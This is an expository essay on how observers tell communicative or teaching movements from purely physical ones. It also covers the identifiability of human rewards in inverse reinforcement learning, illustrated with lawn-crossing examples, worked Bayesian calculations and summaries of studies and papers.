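People sometimes conclude that an odd movement is a message, despite all these other possible explanations. Royka and colleagues (2022) proposed that a movement looks communicative if someone with a physical goal would hardly ever make it. They call such movements rare, and distinguish rarity from inefficiency. Errors, subgoals, hidden obstacles and personal habits all make movements inefficient, but they are common in physical tasks, so they shouldn't make a movement look like a message.

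In the first study, people watched 23 short videos of a dot that represented an anthropologist walking around an island. Royka and colleagues told them that she was carrying out tasks in about half of the videos and communicating with a helicopter overhead in the rest. As a simple stand-in for rarity, they used the wasted share of each path:

$$\text{rarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{shortest distance from start to end}}{\text{distance walked}}$$

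A direct path scores 0, and a path that returns to its starting point scores 1. The more of the path she wasted, the more people thought she was communicating (correlation 0.80, and 0.87 in a replication). A lawn crossing that adds a tenth to the shortest route would score only about 0.09, so by this measure it would hardly look like a message.

The formula treats every detour alike, whatever its cause. Royka and colleagues therefore built a second model, which considers each place g that the walker might be heading for and adds up how well these goals account for her path:

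$$P(\text{physical goal} \mid \text{path}) \propto \sum_g P(\text{path} \mid g)\,P(g)$$

If she zigzags toward a tree, she could still plausibly be trying to reach it, so the path still looks physical. This model's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.77, no better than the simple measure. Its largest errors were on two kinds of path: people rated paths that retraced themselves as more communicative than it predicted, and wandering paths that stayed in one quarter of the field as less communicative. Royka and colleagues suggest that people also care how soon they can tell that a movement has no physical goal. The correlation rose to 0.90 without these two groups, but the researchers chose which groups to drop after seeing where the model went wrong, so this is weaker evidence than a new test would provide.

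The second study varied repetition while keeping the distance walked the same. The anthropologist walked a simple path once, retraced it back to the start, or did that twice. Each repetition raised the rating by about 1.4 points on a scale from 1 to 7. *Movement as a message*, an earlier related study, also found that repetition had an effect separate from that of inefficiency. A difference in method may explain why Schachner and Carey found that more hopping made no difference. Their viewers explained a movement in their own words, while the anthropologist's viewers chose between a task and a message and knew that messages were common.

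The third study comes closest to the problem of the hidden obstacle. People saw the same paths in open ground and with lakes close on both sides, which gave the anthropologist a physical reason for every turn. The average rating was 4.64 out of 7 in open ground but 2.99 between the lakes, and a replication found a similar drop, from 4.92 to 3.06. People were therefore considering both the path's shape and whether the surroundings explained it, so an observer who cannot see an obstacle may mistake an ordinary detour for a message.

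People might have rated the odd paths as messages only because they couldn't think of anything else. To check this, Royka and colleagues showed the same videos to other people without mentioning communication, and asked them to suggest what the anthropologist was doing and rate how hard it was to think of an explanation. The rarity of a path had little relation to this difficulty (a correlation of 0.10). In the replication the correlation was 0.38, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, so the stranger paths may have been somewhat harder to explain. But people could evidently come up with other goals for them, and still preferred communication when it was an option.

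Royka and colleagues then showed people videos of a woman who stopped stirring a bowl to make a hand movement. In some videos she made an ordinary movement, such as wiping her hands. In others she made the same movement in an unusual position, repeated it three times, or did both. When she did both, viewers usually inferred that someone else was in the room (in 95% of trials in the United States and 79% among the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in Bolivia). For the ordinary versions, most answers in both groups were that she was alone. A separate group's ratings of how weird the movements looked did not follow the same pattern, so strangeness alone doesn't explain the result.

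These studies concern messages in general, and a lesson is only one kind of message. The anthropologist, for example, could have been asking the helicopter for supplies. A lesson about the grass works only while the learner thinks the walker is going somewhere, so the features that make a movement look most like a message can make it a worse demonstration.

Treating physical and communicative goals as alternatives also matters most here, because one action can serve both. Royka and colleagues give the example of a person who hammers a nail in front of someone. She may be moving a hammer up and down, driving in a nail and showing how to use a hammer, all at once. They also found that when neither a physical goal nor a message is plausible, people infer that the person acting just wanted to make the movement, but they return to the communicative explanation when an observer is present.

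Another study suggests that a visible physical purpose can even make a movement look more communicative. In *Communicating through Acting* (2025), Gong, Jiang and colleagues filmed a woman making 30 everyday movements, such as drinking from a mug. Her movement stayed the same whether the object was in her hand, on the table but untouched, or absent. The 30 students who watched rated the movements as most communicative when the object was on the table, with an average of 5.29 out of 7, compared with 4.23 when she was using it and 3.87 when it was absent. If physical purposes simply competed with communication, the rating should have been highest with no object.

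The students identified what she was doing in 85% of cases when the object was on the table, but in only 42% when it was missing. Gong and colleagues conclude that a movement communicates best when viewers can recognize its physical goal and see that she isn't pursuing it efficiently. They let the students decide what "communicative" meant, so some may have given low ratings to movements they didn't understand. Still, their conclusion fits a lesson on the lawn better than a strict choice between acting and communicating does.

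### A scratch that might be a gesture

People rarely take scratching for a message, even though it is repetitive and usually has no visible effect, because an itch explains it. *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018) describes a classification of hand movements in which scratching, rubbing and tapping are among those that convey no particular meaning. Symbolic gestures, which people make deliberately to convey something, are a separate category.

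But the same scratch can belong to either category. Royka and colleagues mention ethnographic work on people who make an offensive gesture while pretending to scratch, for example by scratching an eye with the middle finger. If anyone objects, they can claim they were only scratching.

Suppose a woman playing cards scratches her ear. She may have an itch, which is a hidden cause much like the ice on the pavement. The scratch is then the most efficient way to relieve it, so there is no exaggeration to explain. She may scratch her ear whenever she concentrates, which is personal style. Or she may be letting her partner know that she holds an ace. Suppose her opponent starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the partners have agreed on this signal, and that she would scratch in 25% of hands if they have and 2% if they haven't. A single scratch should then raise his estimate to 40%. The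 scratch is 12.5 times as probable if there is a signal, but he should still think an itch or a habit more likely because he thought a signal so unlikely to begin with.

Researchers who study animal gestures look for evidence beyond the form of the movement. *Begging with a Purpose?* (2026), a study of free-ranging Hanuman langurs, recorded whether a monkey checked that a person was a suitable partner before it begged for bread, and whether it stopped as soon as it got some. By the same standards, the scratch looks more like a gesture if the card player first glances at her partner and stops once he has seen it, since someone with an itch would scratch until the itch went away.

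If the scratch is a signal, she is using it to tell her partner about her cards, not to teach him what scratching is good for. A parent with a mosquito bite might make a similar movement in order to teach. She wants her child to rub bites instead of scratching them, so she rubs her own arm slowly and for much longer than she needs to. The rubbing relieves her itch, but she is also a pedagogic demonstrator, because she keeps going to influence what the child believes about treating a bite.

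## Why the same behavior can fit both explanations

The parent who rubs her bite for too long might be teaching, or she might simply enjoy rubbing it, and someone watching her arm cannot tell which. He might find out by watching her for longer or in other kinds of situations. But if both explanations predict the same behavior in every situation, watching her will never help.

### Ties that observation can break

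The simplest case is a version of the lawn example with round numbers. As in Milli and Dragan's original, the route across the grass is at most as long as the pavement route when the grass is fine. Nobody makes careless mistakes, so the temperature is close to zero. The observer starts out thinking the woman on the lawn is equally likely to be any of three people.

| | Feelings about grass | Teaching? | Crosses the grass | Probability after one crossing |
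|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Indifferent | No | Half the time | 0.2 |
| B | Indifferent | Yes | Always | 0.4 |
| C | Likes it | No | Always | 0.4 |

B wants a learner to know that the grass is allowed. The learner starts undecided and takes her to be literal, so he expects her to cross the grass half the time if it is allowed and never if it is off limits. If she crosses, he will be certain that it is allowed, while if she walks on the pavement, his belief that it is allowed will fall from 50% to 33%. Crossing takes no extra effort, so B crosses however little she cares about teaching him.

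The last column follows from Bayes' rule, which gives A a weight of 1/6 and B and C weights of 1/3 each before rescaling. A is now half as likely as either B or C. A single later walk on the pavement would prove that the woman is A, and a long run of crossings would nearly rule it out.

More walks of the same kind cannot separate B from C, provided that B has a new learner each time. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a general version of this. If two possible worlds produce exactly the same observations but call for different actions, any method that relies only on those observations will choose the wrong action at least half the time in one of the worlds. Because the observations are the same, the method chooses any given action equally often in both worlds. The frequencies of the two correct actions therefore add up to at most one, so at least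 one of them is no more than half.

Suppose teaching cooks and fussy cooks wash for exactly the same length of time whenever the robot is watching. If the robot decides to wash for a full minute 70% of the time, it will be right about 70% of the fussy cooks but no more than 30% of the teachers, however many recordings it has.

The proof applies only to observations that the two worlds share. According to the same paper, an intervention, a reliable statement of what the person wants, or a justified limit on the possibilities can still distinguish them. For example, B would have no reason to favor the grass if her learner went home, so she and C are indistinguishable only while the observer sees one kind of situation.

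### Teaching as a reward for what someone believes

B's goal is about what a learner believes, and C's is about the ground. This difference matters only because the reward function has so far covered only the task. If it can also cover what people believe, a teacher is an ordinary reward maximizer.

Recall that, without discounting, the belief gains over a demonstration add up to the learner's final belief minus his first one. With b₀ for his first belief in the truth and b_N for his belief after the last step, N, the teaching part of her reward is

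$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \kappa\,(b_{t+1} - b_t) = \kappa\,(b_N - b_0)$$

Every belief in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels.

The teacher cannot change b₀, the learner's initial belief, so she acts to maximize her task reward plus κ times the learner's final belief. A literal demonstrator whose reward function included the same term would behave identically, whatever changed about the situation, including the lawn or the audience.

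If an observer allows such rewards, teaching is one kind of unusual reward function, so the two are not competing explanations. No behavior could distinguish them, because they are two ways of describing the same person.

Discounting complicates the sum but leads to the same conclusion. Ho and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9 for the demonstrator in their 2018 model. If the demonstration has no fixed end, her discounted gains are equivalent to receiving, at every step, a tenth of κ times the learner's current belief, minus a constant she cannot affect.

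A well-known theorem seems to imply that the belief term should not affect her behavior. The theorem comes from engineers' attempts to speed up reinforcement learning by giving a program bonuses for making progress. These bonuses can backfire. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) describes programs that learned to keep returning to a rewarding area when leaving it carried no penalty.

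Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form of bonus that avoids this problem, in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*. The engineer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the program for changes in potential:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. A program that gets a bonus for approaching the goal loses it by retreating, so it gains nothing by going back and forth. Ng and colleagues proved that such bonuses leave the best behavior unchanged. They also proved that, without knowing more about the task, an engineer can't rule out that a bonus of any other form will change it.

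Without discounting, the belief gain seems to have exactly this form, with κ times the learner's belief as the potential. If the theorem applied, a teacher would act just like a literal demonstrator and would never loop over colored tiles to inform the learner.

Grześ's analysis shows why it does not apply. In a task that ends, the bonuses add up to the final potential minus the initial one. The program can't affect the initial potential, but its actions may determine the final one. In his example, one end state is worth 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other is worth nothing and has a potential of 1,000. Without discounting, the program collects 110 at the valuable end state and 1,000 at the worthless one, so it learns to prefer the wrong one. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever a task ends.

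That remedy would remove the reason to teach. Suppose κ is 5 and the learner starts at 50%. With the final potential set to zero, the teacher would lose 2.5 units on either route, whatever the learner had learned. The grass route would again be one unit worse than the pavement, and she would cross the grass 27% of the time, like any literal walker. She actually crosses 75% of the time because her route affects the learner's final belief and she keeps what she gains by raising it. With discounting, the theorem does not appear to apply anyway, because the belief gain does not multiply the later belief by γ.

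### Limiting rewards to the physical task

To distinguish teaching from a different goal, an observer has to limit what counts as a goal. The natural limit is to let rewards depend only on the physical situation and the person's actions in it. Some patterns of behavior then fit teaching better than they fit any such reward.

Repetition is the clearest example. Suppose a woman comes to a bench where the pavement meets the lawn. She can walk on, or she can loop over the grass and back to the bench. She loops twice and then walks on.

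In the standard decision problem, rewards and the effects of actions stay the same over time, and there is no deadline. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey that compares the economics and machine learning versions of this inference, shows that the best action then depends only on the current state. So the woman faces the same choice each time she returns to the bench. If a loop is worth making, she should keep looping after the second. If it isn't, she should have walked straight on. If it makes no difference, two loops are as good as any other number.

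Discounting does not change this. Let E be the value of leaving now, M the value of looping forever, and g the discount over one loop. The value of making k loops and then leaving is

$$V_k = M + g^k\,(E - M)$$

As k grows, this moves steadily from E toward M. The best number of loops is therefore zero if E is larger and unlimited if M is larger. If they are equal, every number is equally good. Looping twice and then leaving is therefore never the only best plan.

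For a teacher it can be. Suppose each loop takes half a unit of effort and would lose her two more units if the grass were off limits. The learner starts undecided and assumes she is a literal walker with a temperature of 1. The teacher's κ is 5. The last column leaves out the learner's initial belief, which is the same in every row.

| Loops before leaving | Learner's final belief that the grass is fine | κ × final belief | Effort | Total |
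|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 2.01 | 0 | 2.01 |
| 1 | 77% | 3.85 | 0.5 | 3.35 |
| 2 | 94% | 4.72 | 1.0 | 3.72 |
| 3 | 99% | 4.94 | 1.5 | 3.44 |

She should loop twice, because a third loop would raise the learner's belief too little to justify the effort. His belief changes with each loop even though she returns to the same position at the bench, and her best action depends on both. Ho and colleagues designed their model of teaching to capture this kind of behavior, which they illustrate with a participant who went back over particular steps in a particular order before moving on. By contrast, a woman who has no one to teach but gains 0.6 units from each loop comes out 0.1 units ahead every time, so she should never leave.

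This argument is weaker in practice than it looks. A literal walker with a temperature of 1 would make exactly two loops about 9% of the time by chance, so two loops are evidence of teaching but not proof. She may also have stopped after two because her bus was about to leave, her doctor had told her to walk two laps, or her feet had become cold.

All of these explanations add something to the state, such as the minutes left, the laps completed or the temperature of her feet. Observers often cannot see these, and Rawat and Rust explain that economists routinely assume that people know parts of the state that researchers don't. If the state may include the number of laps, a reward function can give a reward for the second lap but not the third, and the argument fails. The observer therefore has to limit both what counts as part of the state and what rewards can depend on.

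The limit does not distinguish B from C either, because C's liking for grass counts as a physical reward and neither woman repeats anything in a single crossing.

### The range of rewards that fit

Even an observer who rules out teaching usually cannot recover a single reward function. Researchers call a reward function partially identifiable if the evidence only narrows it down to a set of candidates. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what these sets look like. They assumed that the observer knows how the person plans and has unlimited data from one environment.

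A person who never makes mistakes reveals which actions are best for her, but not by how much. C always crosses whether the grass is worth 0.1 units to her or 10. We can learn more from a person who makes mistakes at a known temperature, because how often she chooses each action depends on how much better or worse it is than the others. If she crosses 75% of the time at a temperature of 1, the grass route must be about 1.1 units better for her than the pavement.

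Even then, two kinds of uncertainty remain, one of which comes from potentials. Suppose a woman gains three units of reward whenever she steps onto the lawn and loses three whenever she steps off it. If rewards aren't discounted, the gains and losses cancel on any walk that starts and ends off the lawn, so she behaves as if she felt neither. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes this kind of ambiguity as the limit on what an expert's behavior can reveal about her rewards.

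Different reward functions can also produce the same behavior when an action can lead to more than one outcome. Suppose the grass is wet on half of all days, and she finds out only by stepping on it. She may lose one unit every time she steps on it, or two units when it is wet and nothing when it is dry. Either way she loses one unit on average, so she makes the same choices. If a new sprinkler made the grass wet every day, she would still lose one unit per step under the first reward function but two under the second.

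This ambiguity can be serious for a robot that learns in one environment and acts in another. Skalse and colleagues show that a reward function can fit everything a person does in the first environment and still give arbitrary values to actions that have different effects in the second. They note that this kind of ambiguity arises when the reward can vary with an action's outcome, and disappears when the reward depends only on the state and the action.

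A range of candidates is harmless if they all lead to the same decision. The lawn with the longer grass route shows how the range can matter for one purpose and not for another. The woman there crosses 75% of the time if κ is 5, or if she has no one to teach and gets 2.08 units from walking on grass. She might also do some of each. Any combination on the line

$$\text{liking} + 0.416\,\kappa = 2.08$$

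predicts the same 75%, including a κ of 2.5 with a liking of 1.04. The number 0.416 is how much higher the learner's belief would be after a grass walk than after a pavement walk.

Suppose a robot will plan her solitary walks and needs to know how much extra effort a stretch of grass is worth to her. It could be anywhere from zero to 2.08 units. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary candidate from the range and treat it as the truth. Here that could lead to an error as large as 2.08 units.

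They propose choosing the answer with the smallest worst-case error. In this example that answer is 1.04, the middle of the range, and the robot would be wrong by at most 1.04. They use this worst-case error to measure how uninformative the evidence is for a given job. If the robot only needs to know whether the grass is allowed, the error is zero, because the grass is allowed everywhere on the line.

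This approach protects the robot only if the range includes the truth. If the robot considers only literal demonstrators, it will keep a single point on the line, a liking of 2.08, and see no ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their results, which assume that the observer has the right model of how people choose. They note that human demonstrations are rarely optimal and rarely contain exactly the kind of mistakes the model assumes.

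### When the way of planning is also unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who doesn't know how the person plans. They describe her with two parts: a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behavior and contains all her skills and biases. Her policy π is what she would do in every possible situation. They assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so he could learn nothing more by watching. He only has to split it into a planner and a reward function that produce it together:

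$$p(R) = \pi$$

Inferring what a teacher wants, for example, is hard because the same policy can come from a pedagogic planner with an ordinary reward function or from a literal planner whose reward function includes the learner's belief.

Armstrong and Mindermann first prove that every reward function fits every policy, because for any policy one can define a planner that produces it whatever the reward function is. A woman who always crosses the lawn may like grass and plan well. She may also hate grass and plan in a way that always leads her to do what she likes least, or she may want nothing and cross automatically. If a robot does not know which reward function is right, then whatever it does, its loss under some candidate would be at least half the largest possible loss.

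Most people would reject the clockwork toy and the perverse planner as far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, does not justify this, because the far-fetched explanations are among the simplest. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

A planner and reward function together produce the policy, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. Three strange pairs come close to this minimum, because a programmer can build each of them by adding a few lines to a program for the policy:

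- The planner follows the policy regardless of rewards, and the reward is always zero.
- The planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else.
- The planner takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else.

If a sensible pair of planner and reward function fits someone's behavior, reversing both gives another pair that fits. Saying that she dislikes grass and pursues what she dislikes describes her behavior as accurately as saying that she likes grass and pursues what she likes. Reversing both parts adds very little to a program, so the two descriptions are about equally simple.

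The last premise is that any split of behavior into wants and plans that people would consider reasonable is more complex than the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments. A reasonable split would have to specify the size of every human bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. People's judgments about what is rational also differ between cultures, and one person's judgments can change with the order of the questions. Nobody has found a simple method for making the split, despite a very long search.

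They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which the observer cannot get from observation alone.

The last premise is the easiest to dispute. A reasonable split may be complicated, but human behavior is too, so the question is whether the split is more complicated than the shortest program that produces the behavior. That program might itself work through something like desires and plans, in which case the reasonable split would be about as simple as any. Any theory contains information that its data doesn't, so it is no objection that a split contains information that the behavior doesn't. The same objection would give physicists reason to doubt their laws, because "these events happen" also fits everything they have seen.

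Even if the reasonable split is the simplest, the observer still has to choose between it and its reverse. He could argue that the reversed version is a few symbols longer, which would count somewhat against it under a strict preference for short programs, but which version is shorter may depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their own results also depend on the language, since one could invent a language in which the reasonable split has the shortest program of all. They restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined satisfactorily.

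Armstrong and Mindermann argue that counting running time doesn't rule out the strange pairs either. A planner that ignores the reward function runs as fast as the policy itself, and with some adjustments the other strange pairs can be nearly as fast.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept the most natural objection, that people work out what others want all the time and often agree, and infer from it that people must share normative assumptions. In their example, a poker player, Alice, has a strong hand and calls a bet from Bob, who is playing very confidently. She may want to win money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. Both explanations lead her to call, even though the rewards are exact opposites.

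An observer could learn more by examining how Alice reaches her decision, or by watching her when she knows Bob's cards. If she knowingly called against a winning hand, the observer would probably conclude that she wanted to lose. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this conclusion already relies on assumptions about how people plan. Asking her also requires assumptions, because her policy includes what she says as well as what she bets. Her answer shows what she wants only if the observer assumes that she is honest and understands her own motives.

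These assumptions are often easy to accept. Few people would object to ruling out the possibility that a woman crosses the grass because she hates it. Assuming that she is literal is harder to justify, since experiments show that people do teach.

Two papers from 2026 prove similar results for more ordinary ways of departing from perfect planning. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who choose between pairs of options, may pay only partial attention to the difference in reward, and may have a default, a pull toward one option that has nothing to do with reward. In that model, the log-odds ℓ of choosing one option over the other are

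$$\ell = \beta\,(v_1 - v_2) + \eta$$

where v₁ and v₂ are the rewards, β is the level of attention and η is the default. For any rewards and any level of attention, some default makes the formula fit. The woman who crosses 75% of the time has log-odds of about 1.1. With full attention (β at 1), she could find the grass route one unit worse and have a default of 2.1 toward it. She could also find it five units better and have a default of 3.9 against it.

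The paper concludes that neither more data of the same kind nor a starting probability for each reward function can resolve this ambiguity without further restrictions. Teaching creates the same ambiguity in the lawn example, because κ times the difference in belief appears in the same place in the log-odds as the default.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) examines confirmation bias, which can lead people to learn more from good results than from bad ones. A biased person in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased person in another where rewards are scaled differently. An observer who does not know the scale therefore cannot identify the bias just by watching. The paper contrasts passive observation with active intervention.

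### Learners who fit the behavior

An observer can also make the teaching explanation too flexible, because it depends on what the demonstrator thinks the learner believes and how she thinks the learner reasons. The observer usually sees neither, so he can adjust his assumptions about both until they fit her behavior.

Ho and colleagues had to choose temperatures for their 2018 model. They gave their simulated literal demonstrators a temperature of 0.08, so these demonstrators hardly ever made mistakes. But their simulated teachers modeled a learner who expected a temperature of 3, which means the learner expected people to make mistakes often. They chose these values because the resulting paths looked like those of real people.

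The temperature a learner expects strongly affects how much a teacher should repeat herself. In the earlier example, she chooses between a white tile and an orange one that might lose her two points. A learner who expects a temperature of 0.08 becomes practically certain that orange is safe after she steps on it once, so a second step would teach him almost nothing. If he expects a temperature of 3, his confidence that orange is safe rises from 50% to 60% after one step, 68% after two and 76% after three. An observer can therefore explain either one step or many as teaching, depending on which temperature they assume the learner expects.

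The observer can adjust his assumption about the learner's starting belief in the same way. On the lawn with the longer grass route, a κ of 5 explains why a woman crosses 75% of the time in front of an undecided learner. If the learner was already 99% sure that the grass is fine, the observer can still explain her behavior as teaching by raising κ to about 186, which would mean that she is willing to go to enormous trouble to remove the remaining 1% of doubt.

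An observer can explain any action as teaching if he is free to invent the learner, because he can imagine one who takes that action, and no other, as proof of the truth. For example, a woman who keeps to the pavement could be teaching that the grass is fine to walk on, if she and the learner have agreed that keeping to the pavement means this. Such a learner is the counterpart of Armstrong and Mindermann's planner, which produces the same behavior whatever the reward.

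Tests on real behavior can show that a teaching model's advantage doesn't come only from its extra flexibility. With the colored tiles, for example, the teaching model did clearly better than a literal model only for people the experimenters had asked to demonstrate the task.

This is good evidence against a literal demonstrator with the stated rewards, but not against one with a different reward, because neither model included the possibility that the demonstrator might like colored tiles.

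A fair comparison must account for how many learners the observer could have chosen from. Suppose he can imagine ten equally plausible learners, and only one would lead the woman to cross the longer grass route 75% of the time. With the other nine, she would cross 27% of the time, like a literal walker. Averaged over all ten learners, the probability of a crossing under teaching is only about 32%. One crossing is then 1.2 times as probable under teaching as under ordinary walking, compared with 2.8 times if he knew the learner in advance. The same caution applies to tastes he invents to fit a single walk.

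## What changing the context reveals

B and C both always cross the lawn, B to teach and C because she likes grass. To tell them apart by changing the setting, an observer has to give one of them a reason to act differently that the other doesn't share, and some obvious changes don't do this.

### Making the route longer

Suppose a new flower bed adds steps to the grass route, and each step takes one unit of effort. A crossing is worth 3 units to C, so she will accept up to 3 extra steps.

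Once the grass route is longer than the pavement, a literal walker who hardly ever makes mistakes will take the pavement whether or not the grass is fine. A learner who sees B on the pavement therefore stays undecided. If he sees her on the grass, he becomes almost certain that it is fine, because she would be far less likely to stray onto it by mistake if it were off limits. Crossing the grass raises his belief by about 0.5, which is worth 3 units to B because her κ is 6, so she too accepts up to 3 extra steps.

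Varying the length of the detour shows how strong her motive is, but not whether she is teaching or likes the feel of grass. Carelessness helps the observer only a little, because at a temperature of 1 the learner's belief depends only slightly on the detour's length. For a teacher with κ at 5, a crossing is worth 2.08 units when the detour is one step and 1.93 when it is three. A woman who gets 2.08 units from the feel of grass gets the same amount at either length. The teacher would make the three-step detour 26% of the time, and the woman who likes grass would make it 28% of the time. An observer would need about 1,400 walks, each in front of a new learner, before the evidence typically favored the right explanation by 20 to 1.

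A more sophisticated version of this test has the same weakness. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a person whose own reward function stays the same across tasks, while each task adds a reward that the observer knows. In their method, the observer sets the added reward for a state and sees whether she stays there or leaves. Each demonstration halves the range of values the state could have for her, so ten narrow it about a thousandfold. The observer can also search all the states at once.

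In the lawn example, this would mean trying detours of different lengths. The method would quickly and accurately estimate that grass is worth 3 units to C, but it would give the same estimate for B, who doesn't care about grass.

### Adding something else to teach

A better test adds something else that the learner doesn't know about. Suppose a strip of gravel lies farther along the route. It is harmless, but the learner doesn't know that, and he would expect the same penalty for stepping on it if it were off limits. Crossing the grass and crossing the gravel each take one extra step. C gets 3 units from the grass and nothing from the gravel.

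The learner now considers four possibilities, so he starts with a 25% belief that both surfaces are fine, which is the truth. B's total is κ times his final belief in the truth, minus her extra steps.

| Route | Learner's final belief in the truth | B's total | C's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement all the way | 25% | 1.5 | 0 |
| Grass only | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| Gravel only | 50% | 2 | −1 |
| Grass and gravel | Almost 100% | 4 | 1 |

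B should cross both surfaces, and C should cross only the grass. B crossed the grass because the learner didn't know about it, and the learner doesn't know about the gravel either. The people who taught with colored tiles behaved like B when they detoured through several safe colors.

A woman who likes gravel as much as grass would also cross both. To tell her apart from B, the observer could make each detour two steps long and then close the gravel. While the gravel is open, both women still cross both surfaces. Once it closes, the woman who likes both still crosses the grass, because she gains 3 units for two steps. B stays on the pavement, because crossing the grass alone would raise the learner's belief in the whole truth from 25% to 50%, which is worth only 1.5 units to her.

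This prediction depends on B caring only about whether the learner knows the whole truth. If she gave the same weight to his belief about each surface separately, crossing the grass would be worth 3 units to her even with the gravel closed, and she would act like the woman who likes both.

Replacing the lawn with gravel would be a different test from adding gravel farther along. *CRED* (2026), which describes how a robot can choose environments to learn someone's preferences, notes that the same path may cross different terrain in different environments. If the woman crossed the lawn because that route is quiet, she would keep using it after gravel replaced the grass, whereas C would stop. But B would keep using it too, since she would now have gravel to teach about. The swap therefore distinguishes a taste for the route from a taste for grass, but not from teaching.

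### Moving a goal she doesn't want

Some exaggerated movements show where a person is going. Suppose a woman is crossing an open square to a library 20 steps north of her, with an ice cream van four steps to the left of the library. She curves to the right, and halfway there she is three steps off the direct line. She may be showing a learner that she is going to the library and not the van, or she may like the shade on that side of the square.

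Suppose the learner has to guess her destination when she is halfway there. Under the formula that Dragan and colleagues use for legible movement, he is 59% sure she is going to the library if she walks straight, 80% sure if she curves right and 31% sure if she curves left. Curving adds about 0.9 steps. If her κ is 6, the rise from 59% to 80% is worth 1.2 units, which outweighs the extra walking.

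If the van moves to the other side of the library, these percentages swap sides and a teacher should curve left. If the van drives away, or a second one arrives so that there is one on each side, she should walk straight. The woman who likes the shade will curve right in every case. These are predictions from the model, not experimental results.

A person who dislikes the van, perhaps because of its music, would also keep away from it wherever it went. The observer could test for this by parking the van just to the left of the walker's starting point. A teacher would have no reason to curve her path, because walking north would already show that she isn't going to the van, but someone who disliked the van would still veer away as she set off.

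### Recovering rewards from several environments

Computer scientists have also studied what an observer can learn by changing the environment. Their aim is to find the right reward function when several fit what a person does in one setting, not to detect teaching.

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) describe someone in a walled grid who always takes a shortest path to square x. She may care only about x, or she may also get a smaller reward from square y on the way. Moving the walls reveals that she does value y. In another layout, where x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, she goes to y instead, so the observer learns how much she values y compared with x.

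Amin and Singh distinguish this kind of ambiguity from ambiguity about how to write the rewards down. If every reward doubles, or rises by the same amount, a perfectly efficient person makes the same choices in every environment, so an observer loses nothing by being unable to tell such reward functions apart.

They prove that an observer who can design any environment can remove the rest of the ambiguity with a small number of experiments. He first finds the states she values most and least by letting her choose between pairs. For each other state, he then offers her a choice between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. If she is indifferent between standing on the grass and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best state, the value of grass to her is 70% of the way from the worst state's value to the best's. Since he can run these choices for all the states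 at once, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

Amin and Singh simulated a grid of 100 squares to show the limits of a single environment. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They tried 1,300 combinations of a single maze and a rule for picking one reward function among those that fit the observed behavior. Even the best combination produced a reward function that was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

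Most observers can't redesign the world so freely, but two environments may be enough if the observer knows the person's temperature and how often she makes each choice. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, start with a formula for every reward function that fits her behavior in one environment:

$$R(s,a) = \tau \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

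Here π(a | s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this action leads to state s′, and τ and γ are again the temperature and the discount factor. The function v gives the total value to her of being in each state, including everything that follows. The terms in v have the same form as a bonus based on potentials, so the observer can't learn anything about v from her behavior in one environment. On a lawn with 100 squares, he could choose any 100 numbers for v and get a reward function that fits her behavior.

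A second environment with different transition probabilities gives the observer another equation for the same reward function. The two equations must agree for every state and action. Cao and colleagues prove that if the environments differ enough, at most one reward function fits both, apart from an added constant. Changing the discount factor instead of the environment can have the same effect.

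*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test that a computer can run to check whether two environments differ enough. The observer arranges the transition probabilities and discount factors of both environments in one matrix and calculates its rank, the number of independent columns. The environments differ enough exactly when the rank is one less than twice the number of states. In one experiment, two versions of a 100-square grid passed even though they differed only in how often a move went in a random direction (40% of the time in one and 20% in the other).

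They also found that no number of environments lets the observer identify the reward function completely if the state includes something that changes regardless of what the person does, such as the weather. For example, she may be happier on sunny days whichever route she takes, and her choice of route would never reveal it. The observer may still be able to predict what she will do. In a simulated grid with wind, watching behavior under four different wind patterns was enough to predict the best behavior under a new one.

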